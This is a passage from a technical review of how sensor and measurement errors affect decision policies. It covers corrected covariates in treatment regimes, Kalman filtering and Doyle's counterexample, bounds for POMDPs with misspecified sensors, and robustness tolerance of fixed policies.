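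The argument that no correction is needed can also fail when patients are treated in stages. In this simulation, the second-stage value averaged 1 for patients who had received the first treatment and 0 for the others. With one reading and an error variance of 0.25, a reading of 1.5 implies a true value of 1.4 for a treated patient and 1.2 for an untreated one, so a single cutoff for all readings cannot be right for both groups.

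Liu and He (2024), in *Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Replicated Observations Available for Error-prone Covariates*, applied the same correction to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each treatment by regression, starting with the last stage and working backwards. Their simulated patients had two readings at each stage, and one patient in five had a third. The standard deviation was 1 for the true values and 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 for the errors. In each of 500 repetitions, Liu and He learned rules from 2,000 patients and applied them to 5,000 others. The table shows how often the rules chose the best treatment at both stages when the errors were largest.

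| Readings used to learn the rule | Exact values in use | Noisy readings in use |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 76.6% | 63.8% |
| Average of the readings | 87.7% | 71.6% |
| Corrected readings | 96.0% | 71.6% |

The tie at 71.6% is expected from the blood pressure example. The correction adds nothing when future readings are as noisy as the data, but adds eight percentage points when the true values are available.

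These percentages make the rules look worse than they are, because most misclassified patients are close to the cutoff, where the choice matters little. In the simulation, the average outcome is 3.00 if nobody is treated and 3.40 under the best rule. With noisy readings, the corrected rule achieves 3.30. Liu and He list an outcome of 3.11 for the single-reading rule applied to exact values, but that is the attenuated model's prediction, and a direct calculation from the simulation's formulas gives 3.35. Noisy readings therefore reduce the best rule's gain over no treatment by about a quarter, and the badly placed cutoffs reduce it by about an eighth.

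### A trial with two imperfect scores

Both teams also reanalysed Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression (STAR*D), a large trial in which patients who did not recover moved on to another treatment. They asked which patients benefit more from a treatment that includes a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor, a common type of antidepressant. Clinicians and patients each rated the severity of the depression on the same scale. Earlier analyses treated the clinician's score as exact, while the two teams treated both scores as noisy readings of one underlying value.

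Spicker and Wallace had complete data for 283 patients. With the clinicians' scores, the effect of the first-stage treatment depended significantly on whether the patient preferred to switch drugs. With the patients' own scores, the only significant result concerned how fast symptoms had changed before the second stage. Neither result was significant after the correction. The estimated effect of preference fell only slightly, from 2.99 to 2.72, but its 95% confidence interval widened from (0.90, 5.43) to (−0.19, 5.82). Liu and He used a different outcome, a measure of how well patients functioned at work and at home, for 1,438 patients, of whom 377 reached the second stage. Two effects were significant with the patients' scores, but none were significant with the clinicians' scores or after the correction.

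The correction therefore mostly shows that these data can settle little about tailoring treatment. It also assumes that the patient's and clinician's errors are independent. A patient who plays down symptoms on the questionnaire probably does so in the interview too, and then the two scores will agree more closely with each other than with the truth.

### Estimating the noise

All these corrections require an estimate of the size of the error. This is easy to get from independent repeated readings of an unchanging quantity, because subtracting one reading from another cancels the true value. If the differences between pairs of cuff readings have a variance of 50, each reading has an error variance of 25.

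A state that changes between readings makes this harder. Afsharrad and Lall (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Noisy State Observation*, consider an agent that knows the transition probabilities but not its sensor's confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the probability of reading j in state i. The agent repeats one action until the share of time the system spends in each state settles down. It then counts how often each reading follows each other reading. If π_k is the long-run share of time in state k and P is the transition matrix for that action, the frequency of reading i followed by reading j is

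Σ_k Σ_l π_k C_ki P_kl C_lj

The agent looks for the matrix C that best reproduces the observed frequencies.

More than one matrix of sensor probabilities may fit the data. Afsharrad and Lall give an example with two states and two actions. One action always switches the state, and the other switches it 70% of the time, so under either action the system spends half its time in each state. A sensor that reads "1" with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2 then produces the same frequencies of readings as a sensor with the two probabilities swapped. Swapping the names of the states changes nothing the agent can observe, so the agent cannot tell which sensor it has, even with unlimited data.

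Afsharrad and Lall prove that with two states, two actions determine C uniquely if and only if the actions lead to different long-run shares of time in the states. For larger systems, they show that a unique solution exists if C is symmetric and if, for every group of states, at least two actions lead to different shares of time in that group. Symmetry means that the sensor mistakes one state for another as often as the reverse, which is not true of many real sensors. Afsharrad and Lall assume symmetry to simplify the proof and say that it is not essential.

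The second method is Bayesian and lets the agent choose its actions freely. It keeps a probability distribution over possible confusion matrices as well as a belief about the state. This takes a lot of computation when there are many states, since a matrix for ten states has 90 free entries. The update formulas also keep the two distributions separate, although the right belief about the state depends on which matrix is true.

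Both methods rely on known transition probabilities. An operator who knows neither how fast a machine deteriorates nor how often its inspector is wrong cannot use them directly.

### When the record of the action is wrong

The belief update also assumes that the agent knows its own past actions, but records of past decisions can be wrong. Hospital notes may list a drug that nobody gave, or a nurse may enter a drug late. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) studies how to estimate the value of a policy from such records.

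Errors of this kind do not fit the classical model, because a treatment that happened can only be misrecorded as not having happened. They still weaken the estimated effect. Suppose that half of the patients receive a drug and 20% of the records are wrong at random. Among patients recorded as treated, 80% really received the drug, compared with 20% of those recorded as untreated. The estimated effect is then 60% of the real one.

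Bian and colleagues use the patient's next state as further evidence of which treatment the patient actually received. Suppose the record shows no drug, but the patient's condition afterwards is three times as likely with the drug as without it. With the same 20% error rate, the odds that the patient received the drug are 0.2 × 3 to 0.8 × 1, a probability of 43%. Their algorithm calculates this probability for every record, uses the probabilities as weights to re-estimate the error rate and the effects of treatment, and repeats both steps until the results settle. They tested it in simulations in which 5% to 30% of actions were misrecorded, and applied it to intensive-care records of patients with sepsis.

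They prove that the data determine the policy's value if the recorded action, the reward and the next state are independent given the current state and the true action. The record must also be more accurate than a random guess, which rules out the swapped labels that were a problem for the confusion matrix. The true action must affect both the reward and the next state, so the method does not work where a drug has no effect. It may also give wrong results if staff document treatment more carefully for patients who later get worse.

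### Deciding whether to measure

Sometimes an agent can choose whether to take a reading, as when the operator in Monahan's machine problem decides whether to pay for an inspection. Such models usually set a fixed price for each reading. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers measurements that do harm later. For example, a health app that keeps asking users how they feel may annoy them until they ignore its advice.

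In their "actively observable" MDP, the agent makes two choices at each step. It first decides whether to measure, which reveals the hidden state exactly, and then chooses an ordinary action. Let V₁(u) be the best value the agent can expect if it has measured and knows the state is u, and V₀(u) the best value if it knows the state without having measured. If b is its belief beforehand, the gain from measuring is

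E_b[V₁(u) − V₀(u)] + (E_b[V₀(u)] − V₀(b))

where E_b is the average over the belief. The first term is the lasting effect of the measurement itself, which may be negative. The second is the value of knowing the state for the next decision, and it is never negative because V₀ is convex.

The blood pressure example shows how the second term varies. If the first reading is 150, the patient's true pressure is probably below 148 but may well be above it, and an exact measurement would raise the expected benefit of the treatment decision by about 0.96 points. If the first reading is 130, an exact measurement would add almost nothing, since the patient almost certainly does not need treatment. If the extra measurement also made the patient less likely to return, at a loss of half a point, it would be worth taking only after the reading of 150.

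Measuring also makes an unknown model easier to learn. Gao and colleagues prove that the data needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas a general POMDP may need exponentially more. Their proof covers finite problems in which the reward depends only on what the agent always sees.

Gao and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulations of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk more. They simulated 42 users, each based on data from a real participant. The hidden state was the user's commitment to being active, which also served as the reward, so the proof does not apply to this test. Each day the algorithm decided whether to send a survey about commitment and whether to send a walking suggestion. They compared it with algorithms that always or never sent the survey, and repeated each comparison 50 times.

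| Setting | Best algorithm |
|---|---|
| Surveys do no harm | Always measure, with active measuring close behind |
| Surveys do harm, and commitment hardly changes the effect of suggestions | Never measure |
| Surveys do less harm, and commitment changes the effect of suggestions | Active measuring |
| Surveys do more harm | Never measure |

The paper is inconsistent about which level of harm is greater, and the last two rows use the ordering from the passage that lists the scenarios. When surveys did more harm, active measuring did poorly at first because it had to learn about the harm, but its reward later grew faster than that of the algorithm that never measured. Never measuring did much worse when the app had no other evidence of commitment, such as users' unprompted walks.

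The simulations treat a survey answer as the user's true commitment. Real answers are noisy measurements, like the two depression scores in STAR*D, so surveys would probably help less in practice than these results suggest.

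## What happens when the assumed sensor model is wrong?

Even a careful estimate of a sensor's errors will be slightly off, so every agent that relies on one works with a somewhat wrong model. This can have almost no effect, or it can make a well-designed system fail completely. Both outcomes are easiest to see in a family of POMDPs that engineers can solve exactly.

### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

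In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus normally distributed noise. The sensor reading is also a linear function of the state plus normal noise. The controller is designed to minimize a weighted sum of squares of the state and the action, which favors keeping the state near zero without acting too forcefully.

If the first belief in such a problem is a normal distribution, all later ones are too. The agent therefore needs to store only a mean m and a variance P, or their equivalents when the state has several parts. The Kalman filter is the belief update for this case. In its prediction step, the mean moves by the known effect of the action, and the variance grows by the variance of the random drift. The correction step then weights the reading y as in the blood pressure example:

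new mean = m + K (y − m), with K = P / (P + V)

where V is the variance of the sensor's error. The number K, called the Kalman gain, sets how far a surprising reading moves the estimate.

In that example, one reading of 150 gave a belief with mean 146 and variance 20. Suppose the true pressure drifts between visits by a random amount with variance 5. At the next visit the predicted variance is 25, the same as the cuff's error variance, so K is 0.5. A reading of 138 then moves the estimate halfway, to 142, and the variance falls to 12.5. Over many visits, K settles at 0.36 and the variance at 9.0.

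The variance P doesn't depend on the readings' values or the agent's actions. This leads to the separation principle, which says that the designer can solve the estimation and control problems separately. The expected square of the state is m² + P, where m is the estimate. The agent can influence only m², so the best controller multiplies m by the same number that would be best if the agent could see the state.

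Treating an estimate of the state as the truth fails in the tiger problem, where an agent that trusted the first growl and opened the other door would lose 7.5 on average. The agent can become more certain by choosing to listen. In an LQG problem, no action makes the agent more certain, so it has no reason to act just to gain information.

### A wrong noise level

Suppose the cuff's error variance is 100 but the designer still assumes 25. The filter keeps using K = 0.36, and the estimate's mean squared error rises from 9.0 to 25.3. With the right variance, K would settle at 0.2 and the mean squared error at 20. The worse cuff therefore accounts for 11.0 of the increase, and the outdated gain for 5.3. The variance the filter computes for its estimate stays at 9.0, so the agent is far too confident.

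In an LQG problem, assuming the wrong sensor noise variance causes a moderate loss. The estimates are less accurate than they could be, but the error doesn't make the controlled system unstable as long as the rest of the model is right.

### Doyle's counterexample

Engineers knew by the 1970s that this kind of controller is very robust when it can measure the whole state. The system stays stable even if the controller's actions have only half the effect the model predicts (a margin of 6 decibels), or any amount more, and it tolerates a lag in the controller's response of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. In 1978 John Doyle showed that none of these guarantees remain once the controller relies on a Kalman filter.

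Doyle's counterexample has two states, x₁ and x₂, and a sensor that measures only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here u is the action, w is a random disturbance of strength σ, and v is sensor noise of strength 1. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The controller minimises the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets how much deviations matter compared with effort. The best action is

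u = −f (estimate of x₁ + estimate of x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q)

and the filter corrects both estimates by d times the surprise in the reading, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now suppose the action's real effect is m times what the model predicts. If the controller can see both states, the system is stable whenever mf is above 2. Since f is always above 4, m can be as low as one half and has no upper limit. With the filter, the system has four moving parts, two states and two estimates. They settle down only if every coefficient of the polynomial that describes their joint motion is positive. The last coefficient is 1 + (1 − m)df, so stability requires

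m < 1 + 1/(df)

Because d and f are both above 4, the right-hand side is always below 1.0625. An effect 6.25% stronger than expected therefore makes the system unstable for every choice of q and σ. Larger values of q and σ shrink the margin towards zero. The table gives the range of m for which the system is stable when q and σ are equal.

| q and σ | Lowest m, both states visible | Lowest m, with the filter | Highest m, with the filter |
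|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.924 | 1.063 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.921 | 1.056 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.938 | 1.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.990 | 1.0001 |

The system becomes unstable because of an error in the loop gain, the total strength of the path from action to state to reading and back to action, wherever in the loop that error occurs. A gauge that reads 7% high destabilises every design in the table if the filter is designed for an accurate gauge. A wrong assumed noise level does not destabilise the system by itself. When m is 1, the polynomial splits into two factors, one for the controller and one for the filter, and both are stable for any positive q and σ, even if σ is far from the true value.

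With q = σ = 100, a gauge that reads 1% high makes the cost unbounded. If the designer knew about the error, the controller could divide each reading by 1.01 and perform as well as before. The entire loss comes from using a policy that is optimal for a slightly different model, not from sensor noise. The optimisation balances the disturbances included in the model but treats the gauge's scale as certain, so the policy sacrifices no performance to protect against an error in that scale.

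### Choosing safer weights

The usual reply is that sensible design choices avoid the problem. Controllers built on these principles are widely used in industry, often as model predictive control, and a margin as poor as Doyle's seems to be rare in practice. Doyle's example is unusual in that one disturbance pushes both states by the same amount at the same time.

The designer could instead assume that the disturbance enters only through x₂, as the action does. With q = σ = 1 this hardly helps, because the system is stable only for m between 0.91 and 1.08. But the designer can also pretend that the disturbance is much stronger than it is. With σ set to a million, the system is stable for m between 0.52 and 6.05. With σ set to a trillion, the range is 0.47 to 167, almost as good as if the controller could measure both states. Doyle had suggested adding fictitious noise of this kind, and engineers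 developed the idea under the name "loop transfer recovery".

The protection makes the estimate less accurate, because a filter designed for a strong disturbance follows every reading closely, including its errors. If the real disturbance has strength 1, the filter designed for strength one million estimates x₁ with a mean squared error of 35.6, compared with 4.2 for the optimal filter. The reply therefore shows that a designer can get good margins by accepting a less accurate estimate. The optimal solution doesn't include them, so the designer has to look for them and check the margins of each design.

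### A distance between sensors

For other POMDPs, a general theorem needs a measure of how far the assumed sensor is from the real one. The most useful measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same reading. If an agent hears 85% of growls on the correct side and its model uses 75%, the distance is 0.10.

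Demirci and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to compare the belief dynamics of two models, meaning the transition probabilities of their belief MDPs. This distance is the smallest average amount that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the tiger problem, an agent's belief starts at 0.50 and, after the agent listens, moves to 0.85 or 0.15 under the first model and to 0.75 or 0.25 under the second, with equal probability in each case. All the probability has to move by 0.10 to turn one distribution into the other, so the distance is 0.10.

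Let d_T be the largest total variation distance between the true and the assumed distribution of the next state, over all states and actions. Let d_Z be the same for the readings, over all states, and let D be the largest distance between any two states. Then for every belief and action

distance between the belief dynamics ≤ 3D (d_T + d_Z)

If every transition probability and every reading probability is nearly right, as measured by total variation, the beliefs will evolve in nearly the right way. Demirci and colleagues measure total variation on a scale from 0 to 2, which halves the constant. They also show by example that no constant below 2D would work, so the bound can't be much tighter in general.

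A wrong sensor model changes how often each reading is expected to occur, which contributes D to the constant in this bound. It also changes the belief that follows from each reading, which contributes 2D.

The bound is consistent with Doyle's result. If a gauge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, a scale error of 1% shifts the reading by three standard deviations when the state is 300, and the total variation distance there is 0.87. This distance approaches 1 as the state grows. If the state is unbounded, d_Z is therefore 1 even for a tiny scale error, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

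### Nearly identical sensors with opposite effects

Demirci and colleagues show that the sensor term cannot replace total variation with a milder measure that counts two sensors as close if their readings are close. In their example, the hidden state is 0 or 1 and the reading is a number between 0 and 1. The true sensor is useless because its readings are spread evenly whatever the state. The assumed model divides the range into many narrow strips, with state 0 producing readings only in the odd-numbered strips and state 1 only in the even-numbered ones.

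With 1,000 strips, moving each reading by at most a thousandth turns one sensor into the other, and a histogram with wide bars would show no difference between them. But the assumed sensor reveals the state perfectly, while the true one reveals nothing. The distance between the belief dynamics is 0.5 however narrow the strips are. The total variation distance is also 0.5, because it accounts for every event, including the reading falling in an odd-numbered strip.

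In the tiger game, an agent with this mistaken model would be certain of the tiger's side after one growl, open the other door and find the tiger behind it half the time.

Yüksel and Linder (2010), in *Optimization and Convergence of Observation Channels in Stochastic Control*, found similar jumps in the best achievable cost. In their simplest case, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the cost is the squared error of the agent's guess. A gauge reads 0 in state 0 and 1/n in state 1. The readings differ for every finite n, so the agent always knows the state and the cost is 0. In the limit as n grows, the gauge reads 0 in both states, the best guess is ½, and the cost jumps to ¼.

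Yüksel and Linder prove that if the costs have an upper limit and the sensors converge in total variation, the lowest expected cost converges too. Changing the sensor by a total variation distance of 0.01 changes the probability of any combination of state and reading by at most 0.01. For a single decision, the expected cost of any given policy therefore changes by at most 1% of the range of costs, and so does the lowest expected cost. With several decisions, the lowest expected cost still converges if the sensors converge at the same rate in every state.

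They also show that for a single decision with continuous costs and a suitable set of actions, the jump can go only one way. A sensor whose readings are very close to those of a useless one may be much better than useless, but a sensor whose readings are very close to those of a perfect one is nearly as good as perfect. This result assumes that the agent knows exactly which sensor it has, so it doesn't cover an agent that believes it has the striped sensor when it has the useless one.

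The choice of distance also matters for a designer who learns the sensor model from data. Suppose the designer records a thousand sensor errors and uses the list as the error distribution, so that each recorded value has probability 1/1,000. If the true errors vary continuously, this model is at a total variation distance of 1 from the truth, and more data never reduces that distance. A new error will almost certainly be a value not on the list, and Bayes' rule is then undefined because the model gives the sensor reading probability zero in every state. Yüksel and Linder note that if the errors have a probability density, standard methods that fit a density to the data converge in total variation.

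A mistaken starting belief can have the same effect as a mistaken sensor. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) gives an example in which a sensor shows the exact state half the time and otherwise shows 0, as many devices do when a transmission fails. The state is equally likely to be 1 or a lower number, and the cost is the squared error of the guess. If the lower number is 0, a reading of 0 may mean either that state or a failed transmission, and the lowest possible expected cost is 1/6. If the lower number is slightly above 0, a reading of 0 can only mean a failed transmission, and the lowest possible expected cost is close to 1/8.

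A designer who assumes the second case when the first is true expects a cost of 0.125, could achieve 0.167 and gets 0.188. (The paper gives this last figure, 3/16, as the limit of the best cost in the second case, but its formula is for the mismatched policy.)

Errors in the transition probabilities are easier to tolerate. Any model that divides a continuous state into a finite number of cells is at a total variation distance of 1 from the true model, but may still be good. Demirci and colleagues prove a second bound that measures transition errors by the Wasserstein distance. This bound requires the probabilities of the readings to change gradually with the state.

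A sensor with a sharp threshold violates this condition. Suppose the sensor reports only whether an object's position is at least ½, and the object is equally likely to be at 0 or at ½. If the model places the second position slightly below ½, the sensor appears useless, although it actually reveals the position every time.

### The wrong policy and the wrong filter

A wrong sensor model can affect an agent's actions in two ways. The designer uses the model to choose the policy, which maps each belief to an action, and the agent may also use it to compute its beliefs. Demirci and colleagues treat these cases separately, and the single tiger game shows why.

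In the earlier calculation, an agent whose hearing had fallen unnoticed from 85% to 75% earned 0.35 less than the best rule, because it opened a door at a lead of three growls instead of four. The policy designed for 85% hearing opens a door once the belief about the tiger's side passes about 0.983. An agent that kept this threshold but knew that its hearing had worsened would have a belief of 0.964 after a lead of three and 0.988 after a lead of four, so it would wait for four and lose nothing. The entire loss in this example therefore comes from updating the belief with the wrong hearing accuracy.

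The general bounds use the discount factor γ and two more numbers. L is the most that the best value can change when the belief moves by one unit of distance. The other number, k, limits how much of the gap between two beliefs is left, on average, after one more step. Write Δ for the bound above, 3D(d_T + d_Z). An agent that runs the right filter and starts with the right belief loses at most

2LΔ · γ / (1 − γ)²

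compared with the best policy for the true model. If the agent also runs the wrong filter, it loses at most

2LΔ · [ γ / (1 − γ)² + 1 / ((1 − γ)(1 − γk)) ]

The extra term arises because belief errors build up. Each update with the wrong model adds a new error of at most Δ, while a fraction k of the old gap remains. If k is below 1, the average gap between the agent's belief and the correct one is at most Δ/(1 − k) in the long run. With γ = 0.95, the first term in the brackets is 380. The second is 38 if k is 0.5 and 138 if k is 0.9, so the wrong filter raises the guaranteed limit by 10% or 36%. A wrong starting belief adds a further term, which doesn't grow with time because the readings and the movement of the state gradually erase the mistake.

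Both losses are at most proportional to the error in the model, so halving the error halves the guarantee. But the second bound applies only if γk is below 1, and this is a demanding condition. Demirci and colleagues calculate k from two overlaps. The first is the smallest probability that the next states from any two starting states have in common, and the second is the same for the readings:

k = (1 − overlap of next states) × (3 − 2 × overlap of readings)

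In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so the next-state overlap is 0. When hearing is 85% accurate, the observation overlap is 0.3, so k is 2.4 and the condition fails. The machine that turns bad with probability 0.1 has a next-state overlap of only 0.1, so it also fails the condition unless its sensor is almost useless. The formula gives a lower k for a worse sensor, whereas Golowich and colleagues found that a good sensor corrects mistaken beliefs faster. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a wrong filter may do little harm in many problems that violate it.

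An earlier result avoids this condition. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, consider a designer who knows the sensor but has the wrong transition probabilities, and whose agent follows the resulting policy from readings to actions. If the cost per step is between 0 and c, the loss is at most

4c d_T · γ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.95, the bound is 1,520 c d_T. No policy's total cost can exceed 20c, so the bound is informative only if d_T is below about 0.013.

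The bound for the right filter is just as loose. It requires only that the best value change gradually with the belief, which is true of every problem with finitely many states and bounded rewards, including the tiger problem. In the endless game with γ = 0.95, L is 110, the difference in reward between opening the safe door and opening the tiger's. If the agent's hearing is 75% accurate and the designer assumed 85%, the belief dynamics differ by at least 0.10, and the bound on the loss is at least 8,360. The best and worst imaginable results, collecting 10 at every step and meeting the tiger at every step, differ by only 2,200. To guarantee a loss below 1 with this bound, the designer would need belief dynamics accurate to within about 0.00001.

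## How far can a sensor drift before a fixed policy fails?

The bounds in the last section cover whole classes of problems, so they are too loose for judging any particular system. Kraske and colleagues ask a narrower question that has an exact answer: how far can the sensor's probabilities move from their assumed values before a given policy loses more than its designer would accept?

Knowing how much drift a policy can tolerate is most useful when nobody knows how wrong the sensor model might be. Kraske and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers computed the policy with an approximate observation function, so they need to check the policy against the range of sensors it may be used with.

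### The largest tolerable error

Let Z₀ be the nominal observation function, and consider every sensor whose observation probabilities are each within δ of those in Z₀. In the tiger problem with δ = 0.05, this set includes every sensor with a hearing accuracy between 80% and 90%, even if its accuracy differs between the two sides. The largest tolerable error is the largest δ for which no sensor in the set lowers the policy's value by more than the permitted loss. The total variation distance from the nominal sensor is at most δ when there are two possible readings, but it can exceed δ when there are more.

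The set of sensors for a larger δ contains every sensor in the set for a smaller one, so raising δ can only lower the worst-case value or leave it unchanged. If the loss is too large at some δ, it is therefore too large at every greater δ. The algorithm can use this to find the largest acceptable δ by bisection, which tests the midpoint of the remaining range and discards the half that cannot contain the answer. Starting from the range 0 to 1, it finds δ to within 10⁻⁷ in 24 rounds. Most of the computation in each round goes to finding the worst sensor.

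Under this definition, any reading that the nominal model treats as impossible stays impossible. If a designer assumes a perfect sensor, the set contains only that sensor, and the policy appears to tolerate any error. To get a useful answer, the designer must give each possible mistake some probability in the nominal model.

### Why the tiger policy is fragile

Kraske and colleagues tested near-optimal policies on standard problems. In the baby problem, a parent decides from a baby's crying whether to feed it. In RockSample, a rover on a grid decides which rocks to collect, using a sensor that may misjudge whether a rock is valuable. The table shows the largest δ that keeps the loss within each limit.

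| Permitted loss of value | Tiger | Baby | RockSample, 5 × 5 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.141 |
| 25% | 0.015 | 0.141 | 0.706 |
| 45% | 0.026 | 0.262 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.047 | 0.498 | 1 |

In the tiger problem, a fall in hearing accuracy from 85% to 83.5% reduces the fixed policy's value by a quarter. The policy opens a door once it has heard two more growls from one side than the other. Its average reward per game is small because rare losses of 100 nearly cancel frequent gains of 10. The agent meets the tiger in one game out of 33 at 85% accuracy and one out of 27 at 83.5%, and each extra meeting reduces the total reward by 110 compared with opening the safe door. At about 80% accuracy, the agent meets the tiger in one game out of 18, and the value falls from 19.4 to 2.9.

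The tolerable δ does not show how much of the loss a better policy could avoid. In the tiger problem, a lead of two is still the best rule at 83.5% accuracy, so the worse sensor accounts for the whole loss. At 80.3%, waiting for a lead of three would earn 9.5 instead of 2.9, which would recover about 40% of the loss. A low tolerance may therefore mean that the policy is badly chosen, or that the problem is hard for any policy with that sensor.

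Sensor error does much less damage in RockSample than in the tiger problem, where the policy depends on its sensor in every game. RockSample's loss never exceeds 34.8%, even when δ is 1 and the sensor can be as wrong as the definition allows. The rover always knows where it is, and it earns much of its reward without consulting the sensor. In another run on the same grid, only two of 3,840 adjustable sensor probabilities affected the policy's value. Up to the 34.8% limit, the loss grows in proportion to δ, as it would if the policy relied on a single reading of one rock.

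### Sticky and non-sticky errors

Kraske and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sensor error. With a sticky error, the agent has the same wrong sensor model throughout. A non-sticky error may depend on the whole history of actions and readings. Every sticky error is also a non-sticky one, so a policy can never tolerate a larger δ in the non-sticky test than in the sticky one.

Their small rover problem shows how the two can differ. The rover can cross sand that is large-grained and smooth or small-grained and angular, but gets stuck in the other two kinds. All four kinds are equally likely. The rover measures the grain size and then the texture, and each reading is 99% accurate. It drives through if the sand seems passable and takes a detour if not. The reward is 1 for driving through passable sand, 0.9 for the detour and 0 for getting stuck.

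The rover chooses correctly if both readings are right or both are wrong, because two errors cancel. If it chooses correctly with probability c, it earns 0.9 + 0.1c on average when the sand is passable and 0.9c when it is not, so the policy's value is 0.45 + 0.5c. With the nominal sensor, c is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802 and the value is 0.940.

Now let δ be 0.1, so that each reading may be wrong with probability 0.11. With a sticky error, the texture sensor is equally unreliable whatever the size reading was, and

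c = 0.89² + 0.11² = 0.804

With a non-sticky error, the texture sensor can fail often after a correct size reading and almost never after a wrong one, which removes nearly all the lucky cancellations. Kraske and colleagues keep every error probability at 0.01 or more, so

c = 0.89² + 0.11 × 0.01 = 0.793

The policy is worth 0.852 in the first case and 0.847 in the second. For a permitted loss of 10%, the tolerable δ is 0.108 for sticky errors and 0.101 for non-sticky ones.

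The gap is even smaller in the other benchmarks (tiger, baby and 5 × 5 RockSample), where the worst fixed sensors that Kraske and colleagues found reduced performance about as much as the worst history-dependent ones. In the tiger problem, a less accurate growl hurts the agent at every stage, so varying the error does no additional harm.

The stricter test, which lets errors depend on history, is also easier to compute and takes only polynomial time. Although the number of histories grows exponentially, a finite-state controller's future depends only on its current memory node, so two histories that lead to the same node and the same hidden state have the same worst errors. The algorithm therefore needs to consider only pairs of a state and a node. It treats each step as two moves, a change of state with known probabilities and then a reading with adjustable ones. For each pair, it assigns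 as much probability as the limits allow to the readings that lead to the worst nodes, and it repeats this until the values settle.

With sticky errors, the same unknown probability appears at several nodes. Raising that probability may lower the policy's value at one node and increase the value at another, so the algorithm cannot treat the nodes separately. Kraske and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method exists for this version unless P = NP. In their tests, the non-sticky algorithm took 31 minutes on an 8 × 8 RockSample grid, with about 1.5 million states in the combined model. The sticky algorithm took about three and a half hours on a 7 × 7 grid and ran out of memory on a tiger problem with only six steps.

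The non-sticky test may also suit real drift better than its definition suggests. The sticky test assumes one fixed error, so it does not cover a sensor that gets steadily worse during use. The non-sticky test does, because it lets the error vary with the history, which records how much time has passed. It is cautious because it also allows errors that depend on what the controller remembers, and dust on a lens cannot cause such errors.

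### A gauge, a rover and a cancer test

Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for a factory where half the parts are faulty. One uses a 99% accurate gauge, and the other a 90.2% accurate gauge. Both let through about one faulty part in 100 when their gauges work as assumed, but the policy designed for the worse gauge tolerates much more additional error.

Suppose the rule for the good gauge accepts a part after one pass, which lets through 1% of faulty parts, and the rule for the poor gauge requires two passes in a row, which lets through 0.098², or 0.96%. If the factory can tolerate letting through 5% of faulty parts, the one-pass rule fails once the gauge is wrong more than 5% of the time. The two-pass rule works until the gauge is wrong about 22% of the time, because both readings must be wrong before it accepts a faulty part.

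The comparison leaves out how many good parts each rule rejects. The two-pass rule rejects about 19% of good parts even when its gauge works as assumed, while the one-pass rule rejects 1%. Kraske and colleagues' model penalises only the acceptance of faulty parts, so a policy that rejected every part would count as perfectly robust. A tolerance figure, like robustness regret, is informative only alongside a policy's ordinary performance.

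In a larger version of the rover problem, the rover must cross a grid to reach a target. Kraske and colleagues allowed the policy to lose 20% of its value. The tolerable δ was 0.2, so the accuracy of the size and texture readings could fall from 99% to 79%. They ran 10,000 simulations with the worst errors of that size. When the sand was passable, the rover took the detour more often but still reached the target. When the sand was impassable, the rover got stuck more often, and most of the lost value came from these cases.

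In the cancer example, the policy waits four periods, tests the patient, and uses the results to decide on treatment. The test misses 20% of early cancers and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy patients. With these error rates, the policy is worth 98.5 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). The tolerable δ rises with the permitted loss and reaches 1 at a loss of about 48, so the policy keeps about half its value even with the worst possible test.

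Kraske and colleagues attribute this limit partly to the policy's long waits and partly to the low risk of death from untreated cancer, which they put at 0.0012. But that figure is the chance that a healthy patient passes through early cancer and invasive cancer to death in three successive periods, and the lifetime risk is much higher. A better explanation is that the disease progresses slowly in this model. The transition probabilities imply that a healthy patient who is never treated lives for 1/0.02 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.6, or about 62, periods on average. Much of the policy's value therefore does not depend on the test.

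### Planning for a set of models

If a policy tolerates too little error, the designer can look for one that tolerates more. A robust POMDP replaces the single nominal model with a set of possible models. The aim is to find the policy with the highest guaranteed value, which is its value under the worst model in the set. Researchers describe this as a game against nature, an opponent that picks the worst model for the agent.

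The single tiger game shows how much reward a robust policy can give up for its guarantee. Suppose the designer knows only that the agent's hearing accuracy is between 75% and 85%. Any rule based on one side's lead does worst at 75%, so the robust policy is the best rule for that accuracy, which is to wait for a lead of four. It earns 0.97 less than waiting for a lead of three if the accuracy is 85%, and 0.35 more if it is 75%. Waiting for the larger lead is worthwhile only if 75% accuracy is fairly likely or the designer needs a guarantee.

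A robust POMDP may include uncertainty about the sensor, the transitions or both. Many algorithms handle only uncertain transitions, but they can also cover an uncertain sensor if each state records the latest reading, because a wrong sensor probability then becomes a wrong transition probability.

### When nature chooses

Besides a set of possible models, the problem must specify how soon nature's choices become final. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "stickiness" for this and illustrates it with a delivery drone that may drift off course. The probability of drift is unknown but fixed if a dented blade is the cause (full stickiness), and may change at every step if wind is the cause (zero stickiness). Partial stickiness lies in between, as when a city tries out several positions for the monitors that enforce its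 no-fly zones before settling on one.

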